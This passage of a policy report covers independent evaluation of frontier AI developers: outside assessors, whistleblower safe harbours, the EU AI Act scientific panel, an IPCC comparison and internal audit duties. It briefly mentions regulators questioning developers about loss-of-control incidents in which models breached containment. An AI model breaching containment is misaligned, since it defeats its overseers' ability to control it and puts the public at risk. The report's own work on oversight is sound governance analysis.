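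Developers have preferred more discretion. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says outside assessments can add independence and expertise, but recommends them "where appropriate". A developer may have good reasons to decide that another test would add nothing, but it also has an incentive to call outside review inappropriate when it expects a bad result. Someone else should therefore approve exemptions for the most serious risks.

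Regulators can also build their own expertise. According to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, the AI Office has engaged the consultancies Capgemini and Wavestone and France's national testing laboratory to model cyber risks and carry out technical assessments on request. The consultancies can probably supply staff faster than a government can recruit them. But large consultancies also sell services to companies that develop or use AI, so the AI Office should hold its contractors to the same independence tests as the evaluators that developers hire.

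### Protecting people who disclose a problem

Evaluators learn much of what they need from employees, who risk their jobs if their employer objects to what they share. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but other employees may become more cautious either way.

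A safe harbour rule protects people from certain penalties if they disclose a problem under stated conditions. Participants at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought this protection could encourage developers, evaluators and governments to report a risk before anyone has found a remedy. Without it, a developer that warned hospitals about a new kind of attack might create evidence that could be used to sue it.

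California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people within the company, but it doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators. A developer or legislature could fill that gap by letting employees answer an approved evaluator's questions without their manager's permission.

Jackson and colleagues cite the Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model for a trusted third party that could collect reports about AI. NASA has run the system since 1976 so that pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report dangerous mistakes to a body that does not regulate them. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

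Like AI incident databases, the reports reveal problems without showing how common they are. Anonymity would also be harder to preserve for AI. A pilot's report could come from any of thousands of flights, but a report about a very large group of experimental agents might point to one of three developers even after NASA removed every name.

Critics fear that a safe harbour would let companies escape responsibility by reporting their own accidents. A rule could limit this by reducing regulatory fines only for prompt and honest reports, excluding deliberate misconduct, and leaving victims free to claim compensation. Developers that disclose accidents would then have less protection than under full immunity.

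### Bodies that assess the whole field

Evaluators at one developer may find a serious fault without knowing whether other developers' models share it. The EU has created a Scientific Panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities. According to The Brussels Times, its 60 members serve two-year terms and work on general-purpose models, systemic risks, model classification, evaluation methods and cross-border market surveillance. They can also alert the AI Office to systemic risks.

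The regulation establishing the panel (EUR-Lex) calls for highly qualified multidisciplinary and interdisciplinary experts with scientific, technical or sociotechnical knowledge. The Brussels Times lists frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and societal impact among their fields. With this range, the panel could compare a model's test results with evidence about the people and institutions it affects, provided members work on the same questions instead of splitting into technical and social groups.

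Members serve in a personal capacity. They must not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one when they apply or during their term. This rule would not exclude someone who left a developer a month before applying, so candidates must also make a declaration about their independence. The selection rules limit how many members can come from one country, which makes it harder for a single government to dominate.

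The Commission appointed the members of the AI Act scientific panel in June 2026. After a special meeting on 9 October, they contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says that the companies had to address every case in which a model breached containment, including whether the case affected the EU and what they had changed as a result. Under the AI Act, a provider can be fined for giving incorrect or misleading answers to such a request, whereas an embedded evaluator has only the rights in its contract.

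At the meeting on 23 November, the panel discussed the scope of its first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and sociotechnical risks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and loss of control. It is too early to judge whether its advice will change how providers assess these risks. An early test will be whether the AI Office publishes the advice and explains any decision not to follow it.

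Some experts look to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a model for a global body on AI. Its authors usually review published studies rather than conduct new research. They also compare independent climate models and use standard terms for how certain their conclusions are. "Likely", for instance, means a probability of at least 66%. AI developers could use a similar scale, which would make a rating such as "moderate" easier to interpret and to prove wrong.

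The IPCC also has weaknesses that an AI body should avoid. Government representatives approve its summaries for policymakers line by line, which gives them a stake in the result but also a chance to weaken it. Jackson and colleagues report concerns that this need for consensus has exposed the IPCC to political pressure and that the panel has understated the pace of climate change. Governments and AI developers could likewise press for low estimates of risk. An AI panel could reduce the effect of this pressure by publishing minority views and each risk model's estimates, not only the conclusions everyone accepts.

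Speed is another difficulty, because an IPCC assessment cycle takes about five to seven years and AI developers may replace their best models many times in that period. The IPCC is therefore more useful as an example of common language and open comparison of evidence than as a guide to timing. A standing panel could publish short updates when important evidence appears and reserve longer reviews for questions whose answers change more slowly, such as which institutions depend on the same provider.

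### Responsibility inside the developer and duties in law

Outside findings have little effect if nobody at the developer must act on them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) draws on legal analysis and practices from other safety-critical industries to give providers a checklist for allocating four responsibilities.

| Responsibility | Example for a model that could help attack hospitals |
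|---|---|
| Risk oversight | A board committee supervises how the company manages the risk |
| Risk ownership | The head of the product must keep the risk within the agreed limit |
| Risk support and monitoring | A risk team checks the estimates and watches for new attacks |
| Risk assurance | Internal auditors check whether the other arrangements work |

A manager who both owned the product's risk and provided assurance about it would be checking her own decisions. The code also requires providers to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. An auditor with formal authority but no access to the usage logs, for example, will probably miss a fault in the monitoring.

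Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) argue in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that researchers have given internal assurance comparatively little attention. Internal auditors know the company and can follow a problem for years, but the company they audit also pays them. Reporting directly to the board would give them some protection from the managers they criticise. The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks that outside evaluators also be able to report directly to the board, so that an executive cannot soften their findings first.

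Legal duties to obtain an outside audit are uneven. The EU code requires external evaluation, but it binds only the providers that sign it, and the evaluators are contractors those providers hire. The AI Act gives the Commission the stronger power to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but doesn't require an audit. In September 2026, six technology companies signed an agreement at the White House that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. According to NPR, the companies' steps under the agreement are voluntary.

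A legally required audit can still be weak if the developer chooses the auditor, sets the questions and controls the evidence. The law would need to specify at least what access an auditor can demand, which findings it must publish and who can dismiss it. Developers reasonably object that a detailed procedure could soon become outdated, so legislators could fix these terms in law and leave the test methods to a regulator, which can revise them as models change.
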